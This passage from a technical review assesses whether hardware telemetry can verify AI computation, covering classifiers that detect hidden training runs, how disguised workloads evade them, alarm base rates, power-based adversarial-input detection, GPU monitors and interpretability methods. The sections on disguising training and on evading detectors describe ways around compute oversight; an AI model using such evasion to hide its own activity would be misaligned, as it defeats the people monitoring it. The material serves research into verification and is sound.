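All of these methods are harder to apply when someone is trying to defeat them. A developer who wants to hide a training run can change how the program behaves, and both 2026 studies tested this.

Rahman and Tajdari worked in five rounds, alternately designing disguises and retraining the classifier. A classifier trained only on undisguised work missed one disguise completely and recognised several others less than 20 per cent of the time. Once the classifier had been trained on examples of a disguise, it detected that disguise every time.

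A regulator's main worry is a disguise that nobody has seen before. To test the classifier on unfamiliar disguises, the researchers withheld each of 20 families of disguise from training in turn. On average, the classifier recognised 92.2 per cent of the withheld cases, or 95.2 per cent excluding disguises that the researchers had designed by studying the classifier itself. Gargiulo and Kulp quote 98.2 per cent for this test, but that figure is the first study's accuracy over its whole dataset. The classifier had most difficulty with withheld cases designed with knowledge of an earlier classifier, detecting 43 to 87 per cent of them. Training spread over several GPUs was much harder to hide, and the classifier detected at least 99.6 per cent of those cases.

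Gargiulo and Kulp tried four disguises on all 17 of their models. Their detector recognised three of them at least 99 per cent of the time without prior exposure to that disguise. For the fourth, the rate was between 48 and 88 per cent, but it rose to at least 98 per cent when they added a rule that checks directly for the optimiser's dip in power. They tuned this rule to cause no additional false alarms on their own recordings, but it caused some on recordings they had kept out of the tuning.

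Disguise also slows training. In the second study, it cut the number of training tokens processed per second by 28 to 69 per cent compared with ordinary full fine-tuning, so a job that would normally take 100 days would take 139 to 326. For a company racing to train a very large model, that delay could outweigh the benefit of secrecy, though someone fine-tuning a small model for an afternoon might accept it.

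These detection rates would probably be lower against a determined opponent. In both studies, the same people built the detector and invented the disguises, and they had limited time. The rates also assume that the telemetry is genuine. An operator who could forge it would not need to disguise the work.

### When most alarms are false

The proportion of alarms that are correct depends on how common training is among the chips being watched, so it can differ from the 98.2 per cent accuracy.

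If 10 of a data centre's 1,000 GPUs are training, the classifier, with a recall of 98.9 per cent, flags about 10 of them (10 × 0.989). With a false-positive rate of 3.06 per cent, it also flags about 30 of the other 990 (990 × 0.0306). An inspector who follows up all 40 flags will find training in about a quarter of them.

The next table repeats the calculation for other numbers of training GPUs, using the same recall and false-positive rate.

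| GPUs training, out of 1,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 495 | 15 | 97% |
| 100 | 99 | 28 | 78% |
| 10 | 10 | 30 | 25% |
| 1 | 1 | 31 | 3% |

The top row resembles the study's conditions, where Rahman and Tajdari report that 97.4 per cent of flags were correct. The bottom rows are closer to a cloud provider's search for a rare violation among thousands of honest customers. The false-positive rate may also change outside the laboratory, since it depends on what the other GPUs are doing. A data centre that mostly serves chatbots has a different mix of work from the study, in which idle GPUs and cryptocurrency mining together made up 13 per cent of the non-training runs.

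For each window, the classifier estimates the probability that the GPU is training, and the user sets the threshold above which the window is flagged. Rahman and Tajdari suggest a low threshold for a regulator who wants to catch every hidden run and a high one for a cloud provider who does not want to bother legitimate customers. For nine out of ten flags to be correct in the example with 10 training GPUs, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 3.06 to about 0.11 per cent. A higher threshold would lower this rate, but the classifier would then miss more training.

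The probabilities also need adjusting for how common training is in the data centre, because the classifier learned from examples weighted so that training and other work counted equally. Suppose it gives a window a 90 per cent probability of training, or odds of 9 to 1. If 1 per cent of the data centre's GPUs are training, the odds before any measurement are 1 to 99. Multiplying the two gives odds of 9 to 99, or a probability of about 8 per cent.

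Watching for longer could reduce errors if the system combines results from several windows. A day contains 2,880 windows of 30 seconds, so a system that raised an alarm for every suspicious window would produce about 87,000 false alarms a day from the 990 GPUs that are not training. If the system instead required three suspicious windows in a row, and errors were independent, the chance of three consecutive false positives would be 0.0306³, or about 3 in 100,000. On average, the system would then falsely flag 0.03 of the 990 GPUs and still detect 9.7 of the 10 that are training.

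The errors are unlikely to be independent, because an inference program that resembles training in one window will probably resemble it in the next. If every such error persisted, three windows would be no better than one and the 30 false flags would remain. Presumably only some errors persist, but one of Rahman and Tajdari's results suggests that many do. Accuracy varied only from 98.2 to 99.0 per cent across windows of 15 seconds to two minutes. If the errors were mostly random noise, eight times as much data should have removed more of them.

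Comparing GPUs with each other has the same weakness. A large training run occupies many GPUs at once, so a verifier could ignore isolated flags and look for groups of flagged GPUs. This helps against scattered errors, but a large inference service also runs one program on many GPUs. If the classifier mistakes that program for training, the false flags will also come in groups.

A different kind of evidence is more useful for checking a flag than more of the same evidence. An inspector could compare the flag with the operator's record of what the GPU was supposed to be doing, or ask to see the program run. This resolves persistent errors quickly, since one inspection can explain thousands of identical false alarms. Used this way, the classifier narrows 1,000 GPUs down to 40 that deserve a closer look, but it would be a poor basis for automatically cutting off a customer.

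### What the label leaves out

Most proposed rules concern the amount of training, which the label does not give. The revoked US executive order, for example, applied above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A verifier would have to work out which GPUs belong to the same job and add up their time. If each GPU sustains 400 trillion useful operations a second, 30,000 GPUs would take a little over three months to reach the threshold. A verifier would have many chances to notice a run of this size, and a few misclassified windows would hardly change the total. The evidence is much weaker for a fine-tuning job that might need only a few hours on one GPU.

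The label also doesn't show what someone is training a model to do. A bank that fine-tunes a model to write politer letters and a criminal who fine-tunes one to write fraudulent letters could use the same base model, the same software and the same amount of text, and their GPUs would then draw current in nearly the same pattern. To tell them apart, a regulator would need to examine the data or test the finished model.

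Rahman and Tajdari present it as an advantage that the signals don't reveal content, because a cloud provider can check for training without seeing a customer's weights or data. But the signals can still do harm. *PAGE404* (2026) reports that a customer sharing a GPU with another could, without anyone's permission, tell the other's workloads apart with around 90 per cent accuracy or better.

In the loan example, a correct label would confirm that the chip was running inference when the officer submitted the customer's file, but it would not identify the file or the answer.

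## Can hardware show that a model is behaving abnormally?

Hardware measurements can show that a computation differs from its usual pattern, and on very small chips they can do so for a single input. An unusual input produces unusual activations, which change the current the chip draws or the events it counts. A detector that has learned the normal pattern flags the change without needing access to the model. On GPUs, researchers have used related methods to detect hijacked programs and slow machines. None of these studies tests whether hardware signals can reveal harmful or deceptive behaviour by a language model.

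### Altered inputs on a microcontroller

The most detailed results concern adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker has changed slightly so that a model misclassifies them. A few altered pixels might make an image classifier classify a 0 as a 6. In *AdvScan*, Paul and Zuzak (2026) try to detect such inputs from the power draw of the microcontroller running the model. A microcontroller is a small, cheap computer on a single chip. They assume that the device's owner cannot inspect the model but can put a resistor in the supply line and measure the voltage across it.

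Such readings are noisy. In a first experiment, single recordings of a normal and an altered image looked almost identical, and a difference appeared only after Paul and Zuzak averaged 150 recordings of each kind. But an attacker may submit an altered input only once, so the detector has to work from one recording. Paul and Zuzak therefore kept only a narrow band around 26.25 MHz, where the chip's own activity stood out from the noise.

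The owner prepares the detector separately for each class, meaning each answer the model can give:

1. Run about 100 normal inputs of that class and record the power during the model's final layer, which reacted most strongly to altered inputs.
2. Filter the recordings and pick one at random as the template.
3. Correlate each of the others with the template. A correlation of 1 means that two recordings have the same shape, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The results show how much normal recordings vary.

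When a new input arrives, the detector records the power once, filters the recording and correlates it with the template for the class that the model has just predicted. A one-sample t-test then measures how far this correlation lies from the normal ones:

t = (x̄ − μ₀) / (s / √n)

Here x̄ is the mean of the new correlations, μ₀ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the normal ones, and n is the number of new recordings. With a single recording, t is the new correlation's distance from the normal mean in standard deviations. The detector converts t into a p-value, the probability that a normal input would deviate at least this much, and flags the input if the p-value is below 1 in 100,000. With 100 normal correlations, this threshold corresponds to a distance of about 4.7 standard deviations.

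Paul and Zuzak ran three small models, two for images and one for spoken keywords, on two microcontrollers, and altered the inputs with three standard attack methods. Across 318,400 normal and altered inputs, the detector missed 40 altered ones and raised no false alarms. The threshold should produce about one false alarm per 100,000 normal inputs, so the absence of false alarms in a test of this size does not mean the true rate is zero. The p-value also assumes that normal correlations follow a bell curve even at its extremes, which 100 recordings are too few to confirm.

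The version that runs entirely on the microcontroller is open to some doubt. Recording a 26 MHz signal directly requires more than 52 million samples a second. The external converter in the tests records 105 million, but the microcontrollers' own converters record only about 5 million, and Paul and Zuzak do not explain how the filter works at that rate. They put the total time for an answer and its check at 2.6 milliseconds, against just under 1 millisecond for the answer alone. A device can withhold the answer until the check is complete, or answer at once and raise the alarm afterwards.

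They also tested an attacker who knew the threshold and weakened the alteration until the flag disappeared. In all 500 attempts with each attack method, the input no longer fooled the model by the time it escaped the flag. This attacker adjusted only the strength of the alteration, so someone who designed an input to imitate the normal power pattern might do better.

Small classifiers also misclassify some unaltered inputs. The detector raised no false alarms, so it must have passed any such mistakes in the test as normal. The absence of a flag is therefore poor evidence that an answer is correct. Paul and Zuzak point out that a failing chip, an ageing chip or an updated model can also cause a flag, and that the detector cannot tell these causes apart. Each new device or model needs new templates.

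Two earlier detectors used other signals. According to Paul and Zuzak, EMShepherd (2023) measured electromagnetic emissions from accelerators built on FPGAs and was more than 90 per cent accurate, taking 169 milliseconds per check. AdvHunter (2024) used performance counters and reached 98.74 per cent. These figures come from separate tests, so they cannot be used to rank the methods.

### From one input to a shared GPU

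AdvScan worked under conditions that a data centre lacks. The microcontroller ran one network on one input at a time, and a timing signal marked the start and end of the final layer. Each image model had only ten possible answers. Preparing AdvScan in the same way for a language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would require 3.2 million recordings, and even these might not be enough, because the activations that produce a token depend on all the text before it.

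A server also processes many users' requests together. Suppose 64 requests contribute independently to the power signal, each with a standard deviation of one unit. Independent variations partly cancel, so the total has a standard deviation of √64, or 8 units. A request that deviates by 4.7 units, enough to be flagged on the microcontroller, would shift the total by only about 0.6 standard deviations. It would have to deviate by about 38 units to trigger the same flag. Real requests are neither independent nor equally variable, but one person's unusual prompt would be hard to find in such a mixture.

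A machine that serves a single user would avoid this problem. But Paul and Zuzak did not test their method on language models, so it is unknown whether it would work even on such a machine.

### What monitors have caught on GPUs

ShadowScope+, the proposed monitoring unit described earlier, has a software counterpart that runs on existing GPUs. *ShadowScope* reports tests of this software on a data-centre GPU and a gaming GPU. The software reads four performance counters while a kernel runs and compares their rise and fall with a recording from a trusted run. Small marker programs run before and after the kernel to show which readings to compare. The software raises an alarm after four mismatches in a row.

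| Attack | What the attacker does | Attacks detected, average | False alarms, average | False alarms, worst program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | Redirects a program to the attacker's code | 96% | 9% | 25% |
| Layer skipping | Disables part of a neural network | 95% | 2% | 4% |
| Rowhammer | Accesses memory so rapidly that nearby bits flip | 100% | 4% | 12% |
| Slowdown | Triggers memory maintenance that blocks other programs | 100% | 4% | 12% |

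False alarms were most common for short kernels, which gave the software too few readings to compare. When other programs shared the GPU, a normal run's similarity to the reference fell from 0.98 to as low as 0.90. *ShadowScope* warns that this could cause more false alarms but does not measure how many. ShadowScope+ would take readings more often, but it exists only in simulation, where it slowed programs by an average of 4.6 per cent.

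Only the layer-skipping tests involved neural networks, all of them image classifiers. In one test, a normal run showed eight kernels, and the attack made the second disappear. The attack is easy to recognise because it changes which programs the GPU runs, whereas a harmful request to a language model usually doesn't.

In *Seeing is believing*, Chen, Chien and colleagues (2025) tested large language models, but they were looking for faults that slow a job down without stopping it. Their system, Unveil, is for cloud providers who cannot see inside their customers' programs. It takes about 400 readings from the host computer and its GPUs every tenth of a second, and compares each three-second window with earlier windows from the same job. If at least two of three statistical detectors classify a window as unusual, Unveil flags it and searches a library of faults for a match.

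In one test, the researchers limited the power of GPUs running Llama 3.1 70B, which cut its output by 7 per cent. Unveil detected this within 34 seconds. In another, Unveil took 31 seconds to detect fragmented memory on a server running Qwen3-235B, which handled requests in batches. Batching is less of an obstacle to detection here because the fault affects the whole machine. But both faults changed how quickly the models answered, and Unveil would not detect a model that gave harmful answers at normal speed.

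In tests with deliberate faults, only 40 per cent of the windows it flagged matched the expected fault. Chen and colleagues call false positives "inevitable" because of system noise.

Simpler readings can be enough to detect a change in the hardware's workload. In tests reported in *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* (2026), a program imitating a cryptocurrency miner drew 87 watts while the GPU reported that its processors were idle. Less obvious changes are harder to detect. When several processes competed for the same GPUs, *eACGM* (2025) identified the abnormal readings with only 65 per cent accuracy.

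An observer also needs to know what the machine is supposed to be doing. *INSIGHT-HPC* (Kadel and Li, 2026) therefore combines telemetry from computing clusters with information about the jobs running on them, so that an ordinary change of workload is not mistaken for a fault.

### The dispute over malware detection

Researchers have already debated whether low-level measurements can reveal malware on ordinary processors. *On the Feasibility of Online Malware Detection* (Demme, Maycock and colleagues, 2013) reported that performance counters could identify malware, and that after examining a few variants of a malicious program, a detector could recognise many others.

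Zhou, Gupta and colleagues (2018) disputed this line of work in *Hardware Performance Counters Can Detect Malware*. They objected that earlier studies had used too few programs, had often run them in virtual machines, where the counters give different values, and had tested detectors on programs already used to train them. They ran 962 malicious and 962 harmless programs on real Windows computers, 32 times each, and recorded six counters. They then trained six kinds of classifier and tested each one twice, first on new recordings of programs that might have been in its training data, then only on programs that were not.

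Unfamiliar programs made the classifiers' F1 scores less consistent but hardly lowered the averages. The F1 score combines the share of malware found with the share of flags that are correct. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the whole procedure 1,000 times with different divisions of the data, the neural network averaged 74 per cent on both familiar and unfamiliar programs. The best classifier, a random forest, averaged 84 per cent on both. The neural network's score did fall from 79 to 36 per cent on unfamiliar programs in one result, but that drop seems to come from one particular division of the data.

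Their argument about false alarms is stronger. Judging by its results on unfamiliar programs, the random forest flagged about 15 per cent of the harmless ones. A standard Windows 7 installation contains 1,323 executable files, so the random forest would wrongly flag about 190 of them. Zhou and colleagues get a similar number, 198, but they multiply the number of files by the share of flags that are false instead of the share of harmless files that get flagged.

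They also hid ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for the key, inside the text editor Notepad++. The ransomware encrypted one picture every five seconds, and the editor's normal activity masked its effect on the counters. Five of the six classifiers never correctly flagged it.

Zhou and colleagues' deeper objection is that no counter could settle such a case. People use the same operations to encrypt their own files for protection. The difference is who holds the key, which the processor's counters do not record.

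*A Cautionary Tale* (Zhou, Gupta and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up by the same critics, says that many researchers have since avoided the shortcomings the critics identified. Others remained enthusiastic, and *HMD-Hardener* (Dhavlle, Shukla and colleagues) calls hardware-assisted malware detection a "panacea". Neither statement answers the objection about encryption.

*A Survey of Cyber Security Countermeasures Using Hardware Performance Counters* (Foreman, 2018) gives a better defence of counters, although Foreman did not write it as a reply. Many of his examples are attacks that have to disturb the hardware to work. In one kind, the attacker strings together short fragments of a program's existing code, often fewer than six instructions each. The processor mispredicts where almost every fragment will return to, and a counter records these errors. Rowhammer similarly has to access memory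 in a highly unusual way.

The two positions are compatible. Counters are useful when the harmful act is itself an unusual hardware event, such as skipping a network's layers. They are much less useful when the harm depends on what the computation means, as when a model writes a fraudulent letter.

AdvScan shows that differences in activations can affect power draw, so a physical signature of deception is conceivable. To find one, researchers would need to compare recordings of honest and deceptive answers that were otherwise alike, then show that any pattern they found held for new topics and models.

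### What the detector treats as normal

All these detectors measure deviation from a reference, so they carry over any faults in it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that Unveil can miss a fault that is present from the start and stays stable. If the bank's model in the loan example had treated some applicants unfairly since its first day, a detector prepared on that model would treat the unfair refusals as normal. It might raise its first alarm when the bank replaced the model with a fairer one.

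A flag could still help the investigator. If one appeared when the model processed the customer's file, she would have reason to check whether someone had altered the input or the weights, or whether the chip was failing. The flag would show that this computation differed from earlier ones, but she would need other evidence to establish whether the refusal was wrong and why the model advised it.

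## Can hardware show why a model gave an answer?

Hardware measurements alone do not explain why a model gave an answer. Even with a perfect recording of every number a chip computed, an analyst would have to work out what the numbers represent and which of them affected the answer. Existing methods for doing this need the model's weights and structure, and they run in ordinary software.

### The semantic gap

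One cause of the semantic gap, the distance between low-level measurements and their meaning, is lost information. For example, nobody can tell from a power reading which line in a loan customer's file affected the model's answer.

The other problem is missing meaning, which better instruments don't supply even though they lose less information. For example, a full recording might show that when the model processed the word "arrears", the 2,114th number in the output of block 23 was 0.37. The customer can't use this fact, and neither can an engineer who doesn't know what that number does in the model.

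To use such a recording to explain the advice, an analyst has to match the contents of memory to layers and tokens, which requires knowing the model's structure. She then has to find which activation patterns represent things like debt or income, and show that they affected the advice.

### A chip with nothing hidden

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested whether complete data would be enough to explain how a system processes information. Many neuroscientists hoped that larger recordings would do this for the brain, but they had no known answer to check their methods against. Jonas and Kording therefore applied the field's standard methods to a chip that engineers fully understand, the MOS 6502, versions of which ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and Atari's games console.

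An earlier project, Visual6502, dissolved the packaging of several chips, photographed the circuits through a microscope and mapped the connections between 3,510 transistors. A simulation based on this map reproduces the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, generating about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second. Jonas and Kording used it to run three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, which they treated like three behaviours of an animal. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play the games, so they recorded the first ten seconds of each one starting up.

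The researchers knew that a good account of the chip would describe how the processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and switches on the circuits that carry it out, such as an adder that sums the contents of two registers. Most computer science students learn this as undergraduates.

In one analysis, an algorithm grouped transistors using only their connections and found several apparent types, including some that store a state and some that invert a signal. These groups partly matched real functions, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the grouping did not explain how the chip executes an instruction.

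Neuroscientists also learn from brain damage, so Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while disabling any of 1,560 stopped all three games. Another 200 were necessary for two games and 186 for only one. (These counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.) Each transistor that was necessary for only one game belongs to a simple circuit, such as an adder, that the game happened to use while starting up, so the results don't show that the chip has transistors specific to *Donkey Kong*.

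To imitate recordings of single nerve cells, Jonas and Kording counted each time a transistor switched on as a cell firing and compared its firing rate with the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel. A few transistors responded strongly to particular levels of brightness. They examined five of these and knew from the chip's design that none was directly involved in setting the brightness. The correlation probably arose because both the transistors' activity and the picture changed from one stage of the game to the next.

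Analyses of larger groups had similar problems. In a group of 64 transistors, most pairs were almost uncorrelated, but assuming that all the transistors were independent gave badly wrong predictions of how often many would switch together. The average activity in each region of the chip also showed rhythms like the ones neuroscientists often study in brain recordings for clues to how brain regions communicate. In the processor, however, these rhythms were by-products of the computation.

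Granger causality is a method for testing whether one region's past activity helps predict another's. It correctly detected that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. In *Pitfall*, it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

Jonas and Kording also reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six underlying patterns and compared these with 25 known signals. Some patterns followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These signals are real and important, but the researchers could label the patterns only because engineers had already identified the signals.

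The data were complete, but the analyses found only which transistors were active, necessary or correlated. None of the methods recovered the hierarchy needed to explain the processor, in which transistors form gates, gates form adders, and adders help carry out instructions. The games also used many functions at once, which made the effects of any single function hard to isolate. Jonas and Kording thought they would have learned more if they had controlled exactly what code the processor was running, or had known to look for an adder.

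Brown (2014) had made a similar point with a parable, *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*. His fictional neuroscientists measure the heat from a computer's parts, compare 25 working machines with 25 that have broken disk controllers, and learn to diagnose the fault in other machines, but they still do not know how a computer works. Anomaly detectors for AI chips can likewise be useful without explaining anything.

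### How far the comparison holds

The comparison applies most closely to measurements of an AI chip's circuits. A GPU, like the old processor, can run many programs on the same transistors. *Donkey Kong* differs from *Pitfall* because of the program in memory, and the bank's model differs from another model of the same design because of its weights, which are also in memory. A map of a GPU's transistor activity would therefore explain a refused loan about as poorly as the processor recordings explained the rules of *Donkey Kong*.

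Activations are a better starting point because they are more like the variables in a game's program than like transistors, and software can label each one by layer and token. An analyst can also run the model on thousands of inputs that differ in a single detail, such as the applicant's income, whereas Jonas and Kording studied only the startup of three games.

In other ways, a language model is harder to study than the processor. The block outputs alone of the 13-billion-weight model described earlier contain 204,800 numbers per token (40 × 5,120). More importantly, nobody designed the model's internal steps, so an analyst has no blueprint for checking a proposed explanation. Jonas and Kording could tell that the *Donkey Kong* transistors were an illusion because they already knew how the processor worked.

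Their study is good evidence that complete data do not guarantee an explanation. It is much weaker evidence that no method could find one, because they used what they call "classic" techniques and suggested that newer ones might do better.

### Turning activations into an explanation

The simplest tool is a probe, which tests whether activations contain a particular piece of information. To build one for debt, an analyst could run the model on many texts that imply debt and many that do not, then subtract the average activation of the second group from that of the first. The result is a list of numbers, v, that represents a direction in the space of activations. To test a new activation, h, the analyst multiplies h and v number by number and adds up the products. A high total suggests that the model is representing debt.

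A probe finds only what the analyst thought to look for. A feature dictionary avoids this by learning a large set of directions from the activations, so that combining a few of them approximately rebuilds any one activation. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a dictionary for Llama-3.1-8B with about 131,000 directions per layer, 32 times the number of values in an activation.

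Each entry still needs a description, such as "city names". Software can propose descriptions from the texts in which an entry is most active. To score a description, a second language model uses it to predict where the entry will be active in new text, and the software measures how closely the prediction correlates with the actual activity.

Neither tool shows that a concept affected the answer. For that, an analyst has to intervene by changing an activation and letting the model finish. In activation patching, she takes the replacement from another run. Li and colleagues give the example of a model completing "Paris is the capital of". The analyst runs the model on "Rome is the capital of", saves one activation, and inserts it at the same place in the Paris run. Their measure of the effect is:

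effect = d(M(x), M(x; h(x) ← h(x′)))

Here M is the model, x is the original text, x′ is the alternative, h is the chosen activation and d measures the difference between two outputs. If the answer changes from France to Italy, that activation probably carried the identity of the city. This test is more informative than disabling a transistor, because almost any damage can make a system fail, while a correct hypothesis predicts what the new output will be.

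### Finding and changing an unspoken step

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper on Anthropic's Claude models, combines reading with intervention. Its method, the Jacobian lens, looks for concepts that the model could put into words, even if it doesn't do so in its answer:

1. Run the model on 1,000 prompts. For each layer, calculate how a small change in the activation at one token would alter the model's final layer at that token and all later ones.
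2. Average the results into one matrix per layer, J<sub>ℓ</sub> = E[∂h<sub>final,t′</sub> / ∂h<sub>ℓ,t</sub>], where h<sub>ℓ,t</sub> is the activation at layer ℓ and token t, and t′ is the same token or a later one. Averaging removes effects that are peculiar to one prompt.
3. To read a new activation, multiply it by J<sub>ℓ</sub>, then apply the step that the model itself uses to turn its final layer into a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens name the concepts that the activation would tend to make the model mention.
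4. To test a reading, exchange the part of the activation that stands for one concept with the part for another, leave the rest alone and let the model finish.

In one test, the prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

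The researchers repeated this with 50 questions that each require an unspoken step. The exchange produced the predicted answer in 70 per cent of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 per cent on the smaller Haiku 4.5. The "ant" direction might already have contained some of the answer "6", so the researchers also exchanged the answers directly. Exchanging the concepts took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the model than exchanging the answers did, which suggests that the model identified the animal before working out the number of legs.

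Another experiment shows why reading the lens is not enough. The model received a passage in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often whatever the task. When the researchers replaced it with "French", the model said that the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. What appeared in the lens was a cause of the answer in some tasks but had little or no influence in others, much like the transistors that seemed to respond to brightness.

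The method covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly uninterpretable in the first third of the layers. The part of the activations it describes accounts for at most 10 per cent of their variance. Anthropic reports that when its researchers blocked this part, Claude still conversed normally but lost its more complex abilities. Much of the model's routine processing evidently happens outside it.

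### What hardware could add

To use the Jacobian lens, an analyst needs the model's weights to calculate the matrices, and she needs to be able to change an activation in the middle of a run. Ordinary software can do both the calculation and the change. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, a walk-through of the method, reproduces a small example on an openly available model. A hardware device that only records, such as the introspection processing unit described earlier, could not change the activation.

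A recorder could supply a copy of the activations, signed by the chip as evidence that they came from the run that produced the customer's answer. This could also save an analyst from running the model again, although storing the activations of a busy service takes about a petabyte a day. The analyst would still have the same numbers that software could have given her, and would interpret them with the same methods.

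### The case for explanations from the chip

The strongest argument that hardware can show why a model gave an answer is that a complete recording of a chip's memory traffic would contain the model's weights as well as its activations. In principle, an analyst could rebuild the model from the recording and apply any interpretability method to it, so the hardware data would already contain the information needed for an explanation.

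Interpretation is also becoming automatic. Li and colleagues trained language models to describe in words what a direction or activation from another model represents. A future accelerator could run such an explainer next to the main model and sign the descriptions. A probe would need even less computation, about 10,000 operations for an activation of 5,120 numbers, compared with 26 billion for the model's pass over one token. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through a few of many sub-networks, and even a signal as coarse as which sub-networks were chosen can reveal parts of the text.

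These are good reasons to expect that a chip could one day deliver explanations. But the chip would be running an interpretability method that someone had developed for that model, and hardware measurements alone would still not explain the model's answers. An analyst who can rebuild the model from a recording has a copy of the model, which she would have to study like any other copy.

Results from Li and colleagues suggest that this knowledge of the particular model matters. They trained explainers on dictionary entries from Llama-3.1-8B, then tested them on whole activations, which the explainers had not seen in training. The score is 100 times the correlation between the activity predicted from a description and the actual activity.

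| Explainer | Score on whole activations |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 49.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, a larger relative, aligned with the target beforehand | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, an unrelated model | 21.1 |
| Looking up the most similar known entry | 38.9 |

The unrelated model did worse than a simple search. The difference was smaller on new dictionary entries, where a language model judge scored Llama-3.1-8B's explanations 76.2 out of 100 and Qwen3-8B's 70.3. For whole activations, even the best explainer's predictions correlated only moderately with the actual activity. The training descriptions came from existing interpretability software, so the explainers may repeat its mistakes.

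The case that hardware can show why a model gave an answer would be much stronger if someone built an explainer that worked on recordings from an unfamiliar model, without access to its weights and without being trained on its activations. An outside verifier could then learn something about a model's reasons from hardware alone.

### Chips that compute explanations faster

Hardware can also help by running explanation methods more quickly. One widely used method, integrated gradients, calculates how much each part of an input contributed to an output. It compares the input x with a baseline x′, a reference input such as a blank image, and follows the model's output along the straight line between them:

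IG<sub>i</sub>(x) = (x<sub>i</sub> − x′<sub>i</sub>) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x<sub>i</sub> dα

F is the output to be explained, such as the probability that the model advises against the loan. The derivative measures how sensitive F is to feature i, and α moves from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. Sensitivity at the actual input alone can mislead, because if the model is almost certain, small changes hardly affect the probability and every feature looks unimportant.

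Suppose a toy model calculates risk by multiplying a debt score by a missed-payments score. A customer scores 0.8 for debt and 0.5 for missed payments, so her risk is 0.4. With a baseline of zero for both, integrated gradients assigns a contribution of 0.2 to each feature. The contributions always add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline.

The result depends on the baseline. If the bank instead compares her with a typical applicant who scores 0.4 for debt and 0.5 for missed payments, the baseline risk is 0.2, and the method attributes the whole difference of 0.2 to debt. Both calculations are correct for their baselines, so the customer would need to know which baseline the bank used.

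Software approximates the integral by averaging the derivatives at a series of points. With 50 points, this takes 50 forward and 50 backward passes. Each backward pass takes about as much computation as a forward pass, because it carries derivatives back to the inputs but skips the weight derivatives that training needs. The total is roughly equivalent to 100 forward passes.

For a loan file of 1,000 tokens, one forward pass through the 13-billion-weight model takes about 26 trillion operations, or 0.065 seconds on a chip that sustains 400 trillion a second. Explaining one token of the answer would take about 6.5 seconds. Explaining each of 200 tokens separately would take more than 20 minutes.

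Pan and Mishra (2021), in *Hardware Acceleration of Explainable Machine Learning using Tensor Processing Units*, tried to shorten such waits with Google's TPUs. They accelerated a different method, model distillation, which fits a simple model to the inputs and outputs of a complicated one and then explains the simple model. Theirs was a single matrix K that satisfies X ∗ K = Y, where X is the input, Y is the output and ∗ is convolution, an operation that slides one grid of numbers across another. A Fourier transform, which breaks data down into frequencies, turns convolution into ordinary multiplication, so K can be found in one step:

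K = ℱ⁻¹(ℱ(Y) / ℱ(X))

The method finds how much a feature contributes by setting it to zero and measuring how the simple model's output changes. Most of this work is matrix arithmetic, which TPUs do well.

*Hardware Acceleration of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Pan and Mishra, 2023) added integrated gradients and Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value is its average effect on the output over every possible order of adding the features. The number of orders rises from 6 for three features to more than 3.6 million for ten. The next table gives the 2023 paper's times, in seconds, for explaining ten input-output pairs from two networks, VGG19 for images and ResNet50 for detecting malware. The speed-ups are calculated from these times.

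| Method and network | Ordinary processor | GPU | TPU | TPU speed-up over processor | TPU speed-up over GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation, VGG19 | 550.7 | 29 | 15.2 | 36× | 1.9× |
| Distillation, ResNet50 | 1,456.1 | 176 | 36.8 | 40× | 4.8× |
| Shapley values, VGG19 | 580.2 | 77.1 | 18.3 | 32× | 4.2× |
| Shapley values, ResNet50 | 50.1 | 11.6 | 3.8 | 13× | 3.1× |
| Integrated gradients, VGG19 | 443.1 | 17.2 | 4.5 | 98× | 3.8× |
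| Integrated gradients, ResNet50 | 17.3 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 22× | 2.0× |

Pan and Mishra's headline result is that the TPU was on average 39 times faster than an ordinary processor at distillation. Its average advantage over a GPU was 12.8 times in 2021 but only 3.9 times in 2023. The TPU's times had not changed, but the researchers had switched to a newer GPU. The comparison also used 128 TPU cores but only one gaming card. For integrated gradients, the 2023 paper reports that the TPU was 25.7 and 10.8 times faster than the processor, but these figures are probably a mistake because they match the GPU's speed-ups over the processor.

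Most of the gain therefore comes from using any kind of AI accelerator. This is unsurprising for integrated gradients, which mainly involves running the model forwards and backwards.

Later work has focused on saving energy. *ApproXAI* (Siddique, Khalil and Hoque, 2025) targets small devices and replaces exact multiplications with approximate ones that use less power. They report twice the energy efficiency of earlier hardware methods at comparable accuracy. For the Fourier transforms, a solver chooses how much imprecision to allow while keeping signal quality above a set level. The paper also lists earlier GPU and FPGA accelerators, including one that computes integrated gradients on a GPU with unevenly spaced points.

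### Whether a fast explanation is true

A faster chip produces the same attribution sooner, whether or not the attribution describes what the model did. Distillation, for example, explains a substitute model, which Pan and Mishra acknowledge may offer no deep insight into how the original model represents information.

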